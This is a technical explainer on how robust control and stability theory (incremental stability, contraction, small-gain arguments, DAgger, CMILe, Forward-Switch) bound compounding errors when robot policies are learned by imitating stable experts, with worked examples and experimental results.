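# Robust control methods for keeping imitation-learned policies close to their demonstrations

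## What goes wrong when a policy copies demonstrations, and what can robust control add?

Imitation learning methods program machines by example. A person drives a car or guides a robot arm through a task, a computer records what the person saw and did, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces the behavior. These methods are appealing because many skills are easy to show but hard to write down as instructions. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, traces the field to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work, in which a small neural network steered a Carnegie Mellon test vehicle by mapping coarse camera images to steering angles. Robust control is a separate branch of engineering mathematics that deals with controllers that keep working when the real system differs from the designer's model.

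Imitation learning and robust control use the same terms for a machine. The state describes the system at one moment, the action is what the machine does next, and the dynamics determine the next state from the current state and action. The University of Washington's *Imitation Learning* lecture uses the example of putting a kettle in a sink, where the state consists of camera images and joint readings, the actions are joint torques or velocities, and the dynamics come from physics. A policy is a rule that picks an action from a state. The expert policy, which may be a human's or an algorithm's, produced the demonstrations, and the learning algorithm fits the learned policy to them.

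A policy that chooses each action based on the current state runs in closed loop, meaning it uses feedback. A machine that plays back a fixed list of actions runs in open loop, so its actions stay the same even if somebody bumps the table.

Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It uses the demonstrations to learn to predict the expert's action from the state. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses the term for methods that fit the data purely by supervised learning, with no further access to the expert or the system after the demonstrations are collected.

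### How small errors grow

Supervised learning assumes that test examples come from the same source as training examples. This assumption can fail for a policy because its output affects its next input, whereas a photo classifier's mistake has no effect on the next photograph. Bagnell describes a video-game car whose learned policy steers slightly wrong. The car leaves the middle of the road, the screen shows a view that is rare in the training data, and the next steering decision is likely to be worse. He also rules out the usual explanations for poor performance, since a linear predictor was good enough for the task, the error on held-out data was close to the training error, and a very large training set did not help.

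Several quantities are worth keeping apart here:

- Demonstration error is the learned policy's action error on the expert's own states. Behavior cloning minimises this.
- The imitation gap is the distance between the learned policy's trajectory and the expert's when both start from the same state. This is what the user cares about.
- Distribution shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets when it runs.
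- Compounding error is the growth of the imitation gap over time, because each error leads to states where the next error is larger.

Copying errors are only one source of distribution shift. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) point out that wind and other disturbances, errors in the model used to design the policy, and uncertainty about the starting state would push the system off the demonstrated states even if the policy copied the expert perfectly.

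Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave an early answer to the question of how bad this can get. Take a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a learned policy that disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits. The total cost J then satisfies

J(learned) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

One factor of T in the bound counts the steps at which a first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps that mistake can spoil afterwards. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, independent mistakes would average 0.1 per run, while the bound allows an extra cost of 100. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of the horizon.

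Bagnell suggests reading T as an effective horizon, meaning roughly how long any one mistake can propagate, rather than as the literal length of the task. If a system recovers from a mistake within five steps, it matters little that the task lasts a thousand. How fast a system recovers is a question of stability, where control theory has a lot to offer.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also improves on the quadratic bound by analyzing cloning with the logarithmic loss, which equals log(1/p) when the policy gave probability p to the expert's action. With n demonstrations and a finite class Π of candidate policies, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the learned and expert trajectory distributions is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon affects this bound only through the size of Π, when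 the policy uses a different rule at each step. For a deterministic expert, the analysis shows that the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the horizon.

Simchowitz and colleagues argue that this result does not settle the matter for robots, because it needs a kind of accuracy that continuous actions rule out. Two deterministic policies whose torques differ by a thousandth never choose the same action, so the Hellinger distance between them is as large as it can be. The 2010 bound has the same problem, since a learned torque that is always slightly off makes ε equal 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues' own result for continuous actions is worse than quadratic, with errors that can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the expert is stable.

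### Asking the expert to label the learned policy's states

If the trouble is that the training data lack the states the learned policy reaches, one remedy is to go and get them. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record demonstrations and fit a first policy to them.
2. Run that policy on the system and record the states it reaches.
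3. Ask the expert what action they would have taken in each of those states. The answers serve as labels, and the machine does not execute them.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data, fit a new policy, and return to step 2.

In one variant of step 2, the expert chooses the action at a fraction of the time steps, and this fraction falls towards zero over the iterations. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that no decent policy would visit.

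Under the assumptions DAgger's analysis makes about the loss, and with enough iterations, at least one policy in the sequence has a cost of at most J(expert) + uTε plus a constant. Here T is the horizon, ε is the error of the best policy in hindsight on all the states collected over the iterations, and u caps the extra cost of one wrong action when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The guarantee therefore depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake in that system. If the expert recovers within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with T. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

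One of the video game experiments used Super Tux Kart, a racing game on a track that floats in space. A linear controller learned to imitate a human's steering from images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps of data because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. According to Bagnell, it fell off the track three to four times per lap. After 15 iterations with about 1,000 data points each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off.

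In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well ahead of obstacles, so the demonstrations never showed Mario pressed against one. The cloned policy sometimes ended up in that position and stayed there. DAgger averaged about 3,000 units of distance on stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long, farther than cloning and two other iterative methods.

The remedy requires a number of iterations that grows roughly in proportion to uT, and the expert has to label every batch. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could easily provide 5,000 labels in each of 20 iterations. A human expert would have to judge the right steering angle for a car while the half-trained policy drives it badly. That policy also has to run on the real system or an adequate simulator, which is fine for a kart that reappears on the track after each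 fall. For safety-critical systems, Gahlawat and colleagues consider an interactive expert or repeated system access often prohibitively expensive, if not impossible. That leaves a need for methods that limit drift using the demonstrations already collected.

### What robust control guarantees

Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, calls a control system robust if it is insensitive to differences between the actual system and the model used to design the controller, known as model uncertainty. The designer specifies a set of systems that should contain the real one and looks for a controller that works for all of them. Course slides from LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty, distinguish nominal stability, where the controller stabilises the model, from robust stability, where it stabilises every system in the set.

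Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, show why the difference matters with a motor that turns a flexible beam. They model the beam as rigid and design a fast controller that performs excellently on that model. When they add one bending mode to the model, the same controller makes the beam unstable. A second controller passes a test for all systems within a stated distance of the rigid model, a set that includes the bending beam. The second controller is slower, and they plot its response over 300 seconds, compared with about a third of a second for the first.

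Robust control treats disturbances the same way, assuming a limit on their size but nothing about how often they occur. *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* (Tedrake, 2024) gives the example of a drone that will not crash as long as peak gusts stay below 35 miles per hour. This claim can be checked without knowing the statistics of wind. Tedrake also notes that worst-case certificates often underestimate how well the system really performs, and that designing for the worst case can make a controller overly cautious.

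These guarantees rely largely on two tools, Lyapunov functions and gains. A Lyapunov function is a positive function of the state, similar to an energy, whose steady decrease proves that the system settles. It makes it possible to prove stability by checking a single inequality across the states instead of simulating every possible trajectory. Disturbances may make the function rise at times, but the state stays bounded if the size of the disturbance limits the rise. The gain is the largest ratio between the size of the system's response and the size of the disturbance. A gain of 2 means that a push of size 1 can produce a deviation of at most 2.

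### A one-number example

Consider a system whose state is a single number:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t).

With u = 0, the state grows by 20% each step. The expert applies u = −0.7x, which halves the state each step. The function V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function for this closed loop because it falls to a quarter of its value each time.

The learned policy's action can be written as the expert's action plus an error, u = −0.7x + e. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e, where the copying error enters just as a gust of wind would. If the error never exceeds W in size and the state is within 2W of zero, the next state is at most 0.5 · 2W + W = 2W from zero, so the state cannot leave that interval. A state outside the interval moves towards it, and the gain from error to state is 2.

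A learned policy with a constant error of 0.1 illustrates the bound. The state settles where x = 0.5x + 0.1, which is 0.2 from the expert's resting point, exactly twice the error.

Compare a learned policy u = −0.1x. At x = 0.01 the expert plays −0.007 and the learned policy plays −0.001, an action error of only 0.006. But the closed loop is now x(t+1) = 1.1x(t), so the state grows by 10% a step, or about 117-fold in 50 steps. Starting both policies from x = 0.01 gives:

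| Policy | Next state | Mean demonstration error, 50 steps | State after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, u = −0.7x | 0.5x | 0 | almost 0 |
| Constant error, u = −0.7x + 0.1 | 0.5x + 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong slope, u = −0.1x | 1.1x | 0.00024 | 1.17 |

The wrong-slope policy scores about 400 times better than the constant-error policy on the loss that behavior cloning minimises. Yet only the wrong-slope policy diverges, and by step 32 it is already further from zero. The expert makes this harder to detect by driving the state to zero so quickly that most of the recorded states lie very near zero, where a wrong slope adds almost nothing to the loss. If the recorded actions carried noise of 0.01, the difference of 0.006 would be hard to see.

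The slope of the error matters as well as its size. For an error of the form e = a + bx, the closed loop is x(t+1) = (0.5 + b)x(t) + a. The state settles only if b lies between −1.5 and 0.5, at a/(0.5 − b). With a = 0.1, it settles at 0.2 when b = 0 and at 1 when b = 0.4. The wrong-slope policy has b = 0.6, so the state never settles.

Multiplying gains is a quick way to spot the danger. A deviation x produces an error of 0.6x, and the system can turn that error into a deviation twice as large as the error, so each pass round the loop can multiply the deviation by 1.2. The small-gain condition, which Dahleh and colleagues use to test uncertain systems, requires this product to stay below one. The test is cautious and can reject a policy that is stable. With b = −1, the closed loop is −0.5x, which settles as fast as the expert does, but the policy fails the test because the product is 2.

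We can add model uncertainty to the same example by replacing 1.2 with an unknown number c. The expert's rule stabilises the system for every c between −0.3 and 1.7, a wide margin. The rule u = −0.1x does so only if c is below 1.1, so an engineer who had estimated c as 1.05 would have wrongly judged it safe.

The bound of 2W assumes that the error stays below W wherever the system goes, but training measures the error only where the expert went. Bagnell sees a general tension behind this between control theory, which often requires a model or controller that is good for all possible inputs, and statistical learning, where one can only hope to do well on average in high dimensions. Any robust guarantee for a learned policy needs a further assumption to close that gap.

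### Where control theory can enter

There are six places in an imitation pipeline where an engineer can bring these tools in:

- Analysis. Training stays as it is, and the engineer works out how large the imitation gap can become, given how quickly nearby trajectories converge under the expert (incremental stability).
- The loss. Training penalises a wrong slope as well as a wrong action, so that −0.1x no longer looks like a good copy of −0.7x.
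- A constraint. The fit may only return policies that pass a stability test. For a rule u = kx in the example, that means k between −2.2 and −0.2.
- The structure of the policy. The engineer picks a family of motion models in which every member converges, whatever values the fit chooses.
- The data. A robust controller can supply correct actions for states near the demonstrations, doing part of DAgger's job without a human labeller.
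- A second controller. It runs beside the learned policy and pushes the system back when disturbances or model errors move it. Gahlawat and colleagues pair such a controller with a modified loss, because the loss addresses copying errors and the controller addresses the rest.

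## When does a stable expert keep copying errors small?

The expert in the one-number example halved the state at every step, which limited the effect of a copying error to twice its size. All of that expert's trajectories converged to zero, so staying near zero was equivalent to staying near the expert. Most demonstrations don't settle at a single point. A robot arm carrying a cup across a table, for example, passes through each point of its path once, so the analysis needs a kind of stability that compares two trajectories.

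### Settling at a point is not enough

Control engineers often use input-to-state stability, which means that the effect of the starting state fades and bounded inputs have bounded effects. It always concerns the distance from a fixed point, but imitation tasks generally follow a trajectory and have no single resting point. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore replaces it with an incremental version.

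Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, illustrate the difference with a system of two state variables:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂ − x₁².

The function (x₁² + x₂²)/2 falls exponentially from every starting point, so the system settles at the origin. But this does not guarantee that two trajectories approach each other. If one copy of the system starts at (0, 10) and another at (0.0001, 10), the first moves straight down the x₂ axis. In the second, x₁ grows while x₂ is above 1 and reaches about 0.08 before it starts to shrink. Both copies approach the origin the whole time, yet the distance between them grows about 800-fold. If an expert's closed loop behaved like this, a small early error could take the learned policy far from the demonstration.

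Copying errors can also shrink when the system has no fixed point. Every solution of dx/dt = −x + eᵗ goes to infinity, but the distance between any two of them shrinks as e⁻ᵗ. A learned policy that briefly deviated from the expert's trajectory would therefore converge back to it.

The distinction between input-to-state stability and its incremental form matters less for linear dynamics. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024) proves that if a controller makes a linear system input-to-state stable, and the controller's output changes at a limited rate with the state, the closed loop is also locally incrementally input-to-state stable.

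### Incremental stability and contraction

Write f for the dynamics and π* for the expert policy, and add an extra input u to the expert's action:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π*(x(t)) + u(t)).

Now compare two runs of this loop. One starts at ξ₁ and receives the inputs u, giving states x(t). The other starts at ξ₂ and receives no extra input, giving states y(t). The loop has incremental input-to-state stability, or δISS, if for all starting states, inputs and times

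|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ β(|ξ₁ − ξ₂|, t) + γ(max |u(k)| over k < t).

The function β increases with the initial distance and decays to zero over time. The function γ is zero when there is no input and increases with the size of the input. Two runs therefore converge to within a distance set by the size of the input.

This definition leaves the shape of γ open. If γ(s) were √s, an input of 0.0001 could hold the runs 0.01 apart. The exponential version removes that freedom:

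|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ Cρᵗ|ξ₁ − ξ₂| + (CK/(1 − ρ)) · max |u(k)|,  with 0 < ρ < 1.

K limits how far one unit of input moves the next state, and C allows the distance to grow somewhat before it shrinks. The scalar expert has C = 1, K = 1 and ρ = 0.5, so its gain is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

Contraction is a way to establish the exponential version without examining pairs of trajectories. It means that all trajectories converge exponentially towards one another, and an engineer can check it through the derivative of the dynamics. Let J(x) be the derivative of the undisturbed closed loop, x⁺ the next state, and M(x) a positive definite matrix that defines how to measure short distances near x. The loop is contracting if at every x

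J(x)ᵀ M(x⁺) J(x) ≼ ρ² M(x).

Each step multiplies the length of every tiny displacement, as measured by M, by at most ρ. Adding up these displacements along a curve between two states extends the result to states that are far apart. If M stays between two positive multiples of the identity matrix, C is the square root of the ratio of the larger multiple to the smaller. With one state variable and M = 1, the condition is that the slope of the closed loop never exceeds ρ in absolute value.

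Gahlawat and colleagues derive δISS from the assumption that the expert's closed loop contracts. Tsukamoto and colleagues treat a learned controller's error as an external disturbance and obtain a final distance proportional to that error.

*A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) shows that δISS is equivalent to the regularity of value functions when an adversary may choose the reward. A value function gives the future reward from each state.

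### The learned policy as a disturbed expert

Write π̂ for the learned policy and Δ(x) = π̂(x) − π*(x) for its action error. Then

f(x, π̂(x)) = f(x, π*(x) + Δ(x)).

The learned policy's closed loop is the expert's closed loop with Δ as the extra input, and this rewriting involves no approximation. Let x̂(t) be the learned policy's states and x*(t) the expert's. Both start from the same state, so the β term vanishes. If D is the largest imitation gap over the horizon, then

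D ≤ γ(max |Δ(x̂(t))|).

A bound that ignores stability is much larger. *Learning and Control with Safety and Stability Guarantees for Nonlinear Systems* (Tu, 2021) derives one from limits on how steeply the dynamics and the policies can change. In the scalar example, those limits allow a deviation to grow by a factor of 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 per step, because they ignore how the expert's action opposes the growth. Over 50 steps, the resulting bound is about 10¹⁴ times the copying error, compared with 2 times the error for the bound from δISS.

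However, the δISS bound uses Δ at the states the learned policy visits, while the demonstrations cover only the states the expert visits. This makes the argument circular, because showing that the learned policy stays close to the expert requires knowing that its errors are small wherever it goes, and the data support that only if it stays close.

### Closing the loop with a small-gain argument

One way out is to limit how quickly the action error changes away from the demonstrations. Let e be the demonstration error, here the largest |Δ| on the expert's states, and suppose that Δ changes by at most L per unit of distance. At a distance of at most D from the expert, the action error is at most e + LD. The scalar expert has gain 2, so

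D ≤ 2(e + LD),

and moving the D terms to one side gives

D ≤ 2e/(1 − 2L)  when L < 0.5.

The requirement 2L < 1 is the small-gain condition, which here gives a bound on the imitation gap as well as a test for stability.

The error Δ(x) = 0.1 + 0.4x from the one-number example has L = 0.4. If both policies start at zero, where the expert stays, then e = 0.1 and the bound on D is 1. The learned policy, whose closed loop has slope 0.9, settles at 1, so the bound is tight in this case. At L = 0.49 the bound is 10, and for the wrong-slope policy, with L = 0.6, the argument gives no bound.

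The slope limit L only has to hold within 2e/(1 − 2L) of the expert's path, because the state at each step depends only on earlier errors, so the argument can proceed one step at a time. With e = 0.01 and L = 0.25, that distance is 0.04.

It is still a demanding assumption. Ordinary training gives some evidence about e, though usually about its average rather than the maximum used here, and very little about L. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) combines the disturbed-expert view with derivative matching, which trains on the slope as well. A stable expert does not guarantee a small L, and Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially even when the expert is stable.

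The other option is to swap the roles of the expert and the learned policy. Suppose the *learned* policy's closed loop has gain g. The expert's action is the learned action minus Δ, so the expert's trajectory is a disturbed run of the learned loop, with Δ evaluated at the expert's own states. This gives D ≤ ge with no condition on L. In the example with slope 0.9, g is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the bound is again 1. The bound also covers Δ(x) = −x, where the learned policy is stable but fails the small-gain test.

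*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) similarly divides earlier theory into work that constrains the learned policy to be stable and work that assumes a suitably stable expert.

### How many demonstrations does a stable expert save?

In *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021; Learning for Dynamics and Control conference, 2022), Tu, Robey and colleagues worked out how the number of demonstrations depends on the expert's stability. They assumed that the expert is stable and constrained the learned policy to be stable too.

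They start from a weakness of δISS, which does not specify how quickly trajectories converge. For the sum of the state gaps over T steps, it gives a bound that grows with T even for stable linear systems, where the true sum does not. Their replacement is incremental gain stability. For two runs from the same start, with gaps and inputs below 1, the version they use for imitation reduces to

Σ |x(t) − y(t)|ᵃ ≤ γ Σ |u(t)|,  with a ≥ 1,

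where γ is now a constant. For gaps above 1, the exponent on the left drops to 1. Contracting systems have a = 1. A larger a means that small gaps may take longer to close. At a = 2, a gap of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the left-hand side, so it can last 100 times as long for the same total input.

An incremental Lyapunov function can establish this property. The function V(x, y) grows with the distance between two states x and y and decreases at each step, up to a term that depends on the input. An engineer can check these conditions at pairs of states instead of over whole trajectories.

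Tu and colleagues also built a family of systems in which they could set the stability directly:

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηx(t)|x(t)|ᵖ/(1 + |x(t)|ᵖ) + ηu(t).

Here a = 1 + p, provided the step size η is small enough. The system behaves like a stable linear one far from zero but recovers slowly near it. For example, with η = 0.3, a state of 0.1 shrinks by about 2.7% per step when p = 1 but by only 0.03% when p = 3.

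Under this kind of stability, the sum of the state gaps grows at most as T to the power 1 − 1/a, for a given total action error. Let q be the number of parameters in the policy and ε the target for the total action error on the learned policy's own states. Constrained behavior cloning then needs a number of trajectories on the order of

m ≈ q · T^(2a − 2/a) / ε^(2a),

leaving out constants. For a contracting expert this is q/ε², with no dependence on the horizon. The number grows more slowly than the horizon as long as a is below about 1.281. At a = 2 it grows as T³, and halving the error takes 16 times as many trajectories instead of 4. These are numbers that suffice under the theorem, so a learner may need fewer.

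### The algorithm and its tests

Besides constrained cloning, Tu and colleagues analyse an iterative method called CMILe, for Constrained Mixing Iterative Learning. It hands control over gradually:

1. Start with the expert as the current policy.
2. Run the current policy and ask the expert for the right action in each state it reaches.
3. Fit a new policy to those answers. It has to stay close to the current policy on these states, and the mixture in step 4 has to be incrementally gain stable.
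4. Replace the current policy with a mixture that gives weight α to the new policy and 1 − α to the current one. Return to step 2.
5. At the end, remove the expert's remaining share from the mixture and rescale the rest.

Tu and colleagues' first experiment uses α = 0.15 and 25 rounds, which leaves the expert's share under 2%. In theory, CMILe has a worse guarantee than constrained cloning, because the number of trajectories it needs grows more slowly than the horizon only when a is below about 1.144. Tu and colleagues say their experiments suggest the opposite ranking, and they leave the discrepancy as an open question.

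The first experiment used a ten-dimensional version of the tunable system. Each method had 250 trajectories of 100 steps, and some versions added a penalty for violating the stability condition. The table gives the median distance between the learned policy's final state and the expert's:

| Method | p = 1 | p = 3 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.335 | 1.128 | 2.067 |
| Behavior cloning with stability penalty | 0.149 | 0.829 | 1.899 |
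| CMILe | 0.199 | 1.099 | 1.535 |
| CMILe with stability penalty | 0.167 | 0.852 | 1.236 |
| DAgger | 0.318 | 0.764 | 0.948 |
| DAgger with stability penalty | 0.195 | 0.654 | 0.992 |

Less stable experts were harder to copy with every method, and the penalty helped in nearly every case, which supports the general claim. The experiment does not test the predicted dependence on the horizon, because the horizon stayed at 100. Also, a was at least 2 for every p tested, well outside the range where the theory guarantees slow growth. Medians also hide occasional runs that diverge.

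The second experiment simulated the Laikago, a four-legged robot, walking sideways for 1,000 steps under random pushes. The expert used model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short way ahead at every step but carries out only the first action of each plan. The learned policy had to reproduce the forces on the standing legs. Tu and colleagues made the task less stable by raising the walking speed. More data improved behavior cloning at 0.2 metres per second but did not reduce its action error at 0.3 or 0.4. With a version of CMILe that kept the data from all earlier rounds, the robot did not fall at 0.2 or 0.3. Speed is only a stand-in for stability here, because nobody measured the value of a for the robot.

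### The constraint that the experiments dropped

The theorems require the learned policy to be incrementally gain stable, and Tu and colleagues show why this matters with a counterexample. Two state variables double at every step unless the controller acts, and the expert cancels both at once. In nearly all runs, only the first variable starts away from zero, and there is at least about an 18% chance that this is true of every demonstration. A policy that ignores the second variable then fits the data perfectly, but its error doubles at every step on the rare runs where that variable starts away from zero.

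The constraint is hard to enforce because it has to hold for every state in a region, while training uses only a finite set of states. If the engineer knows an incremental Lyapunov function for the expert, training can approximate the constraint by enforcing it along the recorded trajectories. Otherwise the engineer has to learn such a function from data or search for it together with the policy, which can be computationally difficult.

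Tu and colleagues dropped the constraint from their main implementation, including the robot experiment. They justified this with a test on a linear system with ten state variables, where the constraint affected CMILe only when the expert was close to instability and data were scarce. They suggest that good policies are naturally stabilising. The same test gives some reason for caution, though, since plain behavior cloning ended at a median distance of 504 from its target after 200 demonstrations, even with the most stable expert. Tu's slides list it as an open question whether the learned policies can be proved stable without the constraint.

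Later measurements cast doubt on the optimistic answer for robot manipulation. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) finds few cases that can confidently be called stable across three collections of robot tasks, and concludes that imitation alone is unlikely to produce closed-loop stability reliably.

### Training on the learned policy's own states

The constraint becomes unnecessary if training measures the action error in the states the learned policy visits. Ahn, Mhammedi and colleagues (2022) did this for MPC experts in *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning*. MPC suits the approach because its planner can supply the right action in any state where its optimisation problem has a solution. Copying the planner is useful because it has to solve that problem at every step, while a neural network only evaluates a formula, which is faster.

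Their starting point is the Forward algorithm, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2010. It learns a separate policy for each time step:

1. Draw starting states, ask the expert for its actions there, and fit the policy for step 0.
2. For each later step t, run the finished policies for steps 0 to t − 1 from new starting states. Ask the expert what it would do in the states they reach, and fit the policy for step t to the answers.

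Later training never changes the earlier policies, so the policy for step t runs on the same distribution of states it was trained on. An ordinary supervised-learning bound therefore applies to exactly the quantity in the δISS argument. Neither a slope limit L nor a stability constraint on the learned policy is necessary.

The expert still has to tolerate the errors that remain. Ahn and colleagues therefore imitate a robust form of MPC, which plans with tighter limits on states and actions so that disturbances up to size ε cannot push the system past the real limits. They allow for deviations of up to τε/(1 − ρ), where the underlying feedback loop shrinks deviations at least as fast as τρᵗ. The factor τ/(1 − ρ) is the same kind of gain as before, and it equals 2 for the scalar expert.

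Learning a separate policy for each step would be impractical over long horizons. Linear systems don't need one for every step, because MPC coincides with a known linear feedback rule once the state is close enough to the target that the limits no longer matter. Ahn and colleagues' modified algorithm, Forward-Switch, stops learning when all sampled trajectories have reached that region and uses the linear rule from then on. Once the horizon is long enough to reach the region, the number of demonstrations in their guarantee grows only logarithmically with the horizon.

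The simulations ran unstable linear systems for 30 steps. With three state variables, Forward's average cost was below 1.2 times the expert's, while behavior cloning's was above 40 times even with 900 demonstrations. With five variables, Forward's cost stayed below 1.13 times the expert's with 450 demonstrations, while cloning's was above 240 times with 900. Forward-Switch's cost was about 1.03 times the expert's with 180 demonstrations, while plain Forward's was still about 35 times with 210. On several two-variable systems, however, Forward and cloning performed about equally well. The simulations omitted the theory's terminal constraint, which requires each plan to end in the safe region.

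Forward-Switch depends on linear dynamics and an exact model, but the benefit of training on the learner's own states seems to extend beyond that setting. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves for a nonlinear plasma control problem that keeping the action error small on those states reduces error growth from exponential to polynomial, if the learned control field varies smoothly in space.

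Like DAgger, these methods have to run a half-trained policy, which is a drawback on a physical machine. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) addresses this for steering by letting only policies with a stability certificate gather new data. It reintroduces the stability constraint, this time to protect the vehicle during training.

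## Why can errors grow exponentially even when the expert is stable?

The guarantees in the previous section needed more than demonstrations from a stable expert. Tu and colleagues constrained the learned policy to be stable, which is hard to do without knowing the dynamics, while Ahn and colleagues ran half-trained policies and asked the expert for more labels. Many robots learn without either method. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is stable.

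### What the first bound assumes

Their first result concerns systems that are about as well behaved as a control engineer could ask for. The dynamics and the expert policy are deterministic and smooth. The system is exponentially δISS in closed loop with the expert. It also has this property in open loop, so two runs that receive the same fixed list of actions converge. Three conditions describe the learner:

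- Learning is non-interactive. The algorithm receives n demonstrations of T steps each, and it cannot query the expert or try anything out on the system.
- The dynamics are unknown to the algorithm.
- The learned policy is "simple". It has no memory, its average action is a smooth function of the current state, and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state. A smooth deterministic network qualifies, and so does one that adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance.

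For a certain family of such systems, an algorithm exists whose demonstration error is at most of order εₙ = n^(−s/k). Here k is the number of inputs and s the smoothness of a function that the learner has to fit. But for every algorithm that meets the three conditions, at least one system in the family gives an expected extra cost of at least

c · min{1.05ᵀ εₙ, 1/(ML²)}.

The constant c depends only on k and s, and L and M limit the slope and curvature of the learned policy. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. With s/k = 1/2, extending the task by 100 steps requires about 17,000 times as many demonstrations to keep the bound the same.

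The bound applies however the algorithm uses the data. It covers behavior cloning, offline reinforcement learning that knows the cost function, and methods that infer the expert's goals from the demonstrations. A companion theorem shows that the growth happens with at least a constant probability, so it is not due only to a few rare runs.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof uses two systems with two state variables each, together with an expert for each system. Setting Simchowitz and colleagues' free parameter to 0.2 gives these numbers, where x⁺ is again the next state:

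| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics of x₁ | x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + u₁ | x₁⁺ = −0.95x₁ + 0.3x₂ + u₁ |
| Dynamics of x₂ | x₂⁺ = −0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₂ | x₂⁺ = 0.6x₂ + u₂ |
| Expert's u₁ | −1.2x₁ − 0.3x₂ | 0.95x₁ − 0.3x₂ |
| Expert's u₂ | 0.3x₁ | 0 |

Without control input, both systems settle at zero. With its own expert, each system follows the same closed loop, x₁⁺ = 0 and x₂⁺ = 0.6x₂. If the experts swap systems, x₁ is multiplied by −2.15 or 2.15 at every step, so it more than doubles in size each time.

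Suppose all demonstrations near the origin start with x₁ = 0. Then x₁ stays at 0, both experts play u₁ = −0.3x₂ and u₂ = 0, and both systems produce the same data. A smooth policy that fits these data has the form u₁ = ax₁ − 0.3x₂ close to the origin, but the data do not determine a. The learned closed loop multiplies x₁ by 1.2 + a on System A and by a − 0.95 on System B. These factors differ by 2.15, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. With the best compromise, a = −0.125, the factor has magnitude 1.075 on either system, and x₁ grows about 1,400-fold in 100 steps.

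Setting a = 0 fails on System A even though that system settles on its own. It settles because x₁ pushes x₂ down as it grows, and x₂ then pulls x₁ back. The expert's −0.3x₂ term cancels this pull, but its −1.2x₁ term replaces it. A policy fitted to data in which x₁ never moved copies the −0.3x₂ term without the −1.2x₁ term.

The expert's loop is stable, but the small-gain condition from the previous section fails. The gain from an action error to x₁ is 1, and the slope of the error along x₁ is a + 1.2 on System A and a − 0.95 on System B. No value of a makes both slopes less than 1 in absolute value.

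Something still has to move x₁ away from zero. Simchowitz and colleagues add a second region of the state space, where half of the runs start. There, the next value of x₁ is g(x) − u₁, where g is an unknown nonlinear function, and the expert chooses u₁ = g(x) to make that value exactly zero. The learned policy has only an estimate of g, so it leaves x₁ slightly off zero, and that small error then grows.

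A policy that always outputs zero would be stable on both systems, but it would ignore the −0.3x₂ in every demonstration. The learner therefore has to choose between copying the data well and staying stable. An algorithm that knew the dynamics would not face this choice, because it could discard every policy that fails to stabilise the real system. As the previous section showed, errors do not compound when the learned loop is stable.

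### Policies that escape the first bound

Each part of the "simple" condition matters, and an even smaller system shows why:

x⁺ = ξρx + u,

where the learner knows ρ, which is larger than 1, but does not know whether the sign ξ is 1 or −1. A smooth policy without memory behaves like u = kx near zero, and its closed loop grows for at least one of the two signs. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several policies that avoid this:

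- Alternate between u = −ρx and u = ρx. One of the two cancels the dynamics exactly, so the state is zero after at most two steps.
- Use memory. One observed transition is enough to work out ξρ and cancel it from then on.
- Toss a coin at each step between −ρx and ρx. The right choice sends the state to zero for good, and the wrong one multiplies it by 2ρ.
- Choose between −ρx and ρx according to which of a series of ever smaller intervals contains |x|. This rule is deterministic, but it switches infinitely often as x approaches zero, so it is far from smooth.

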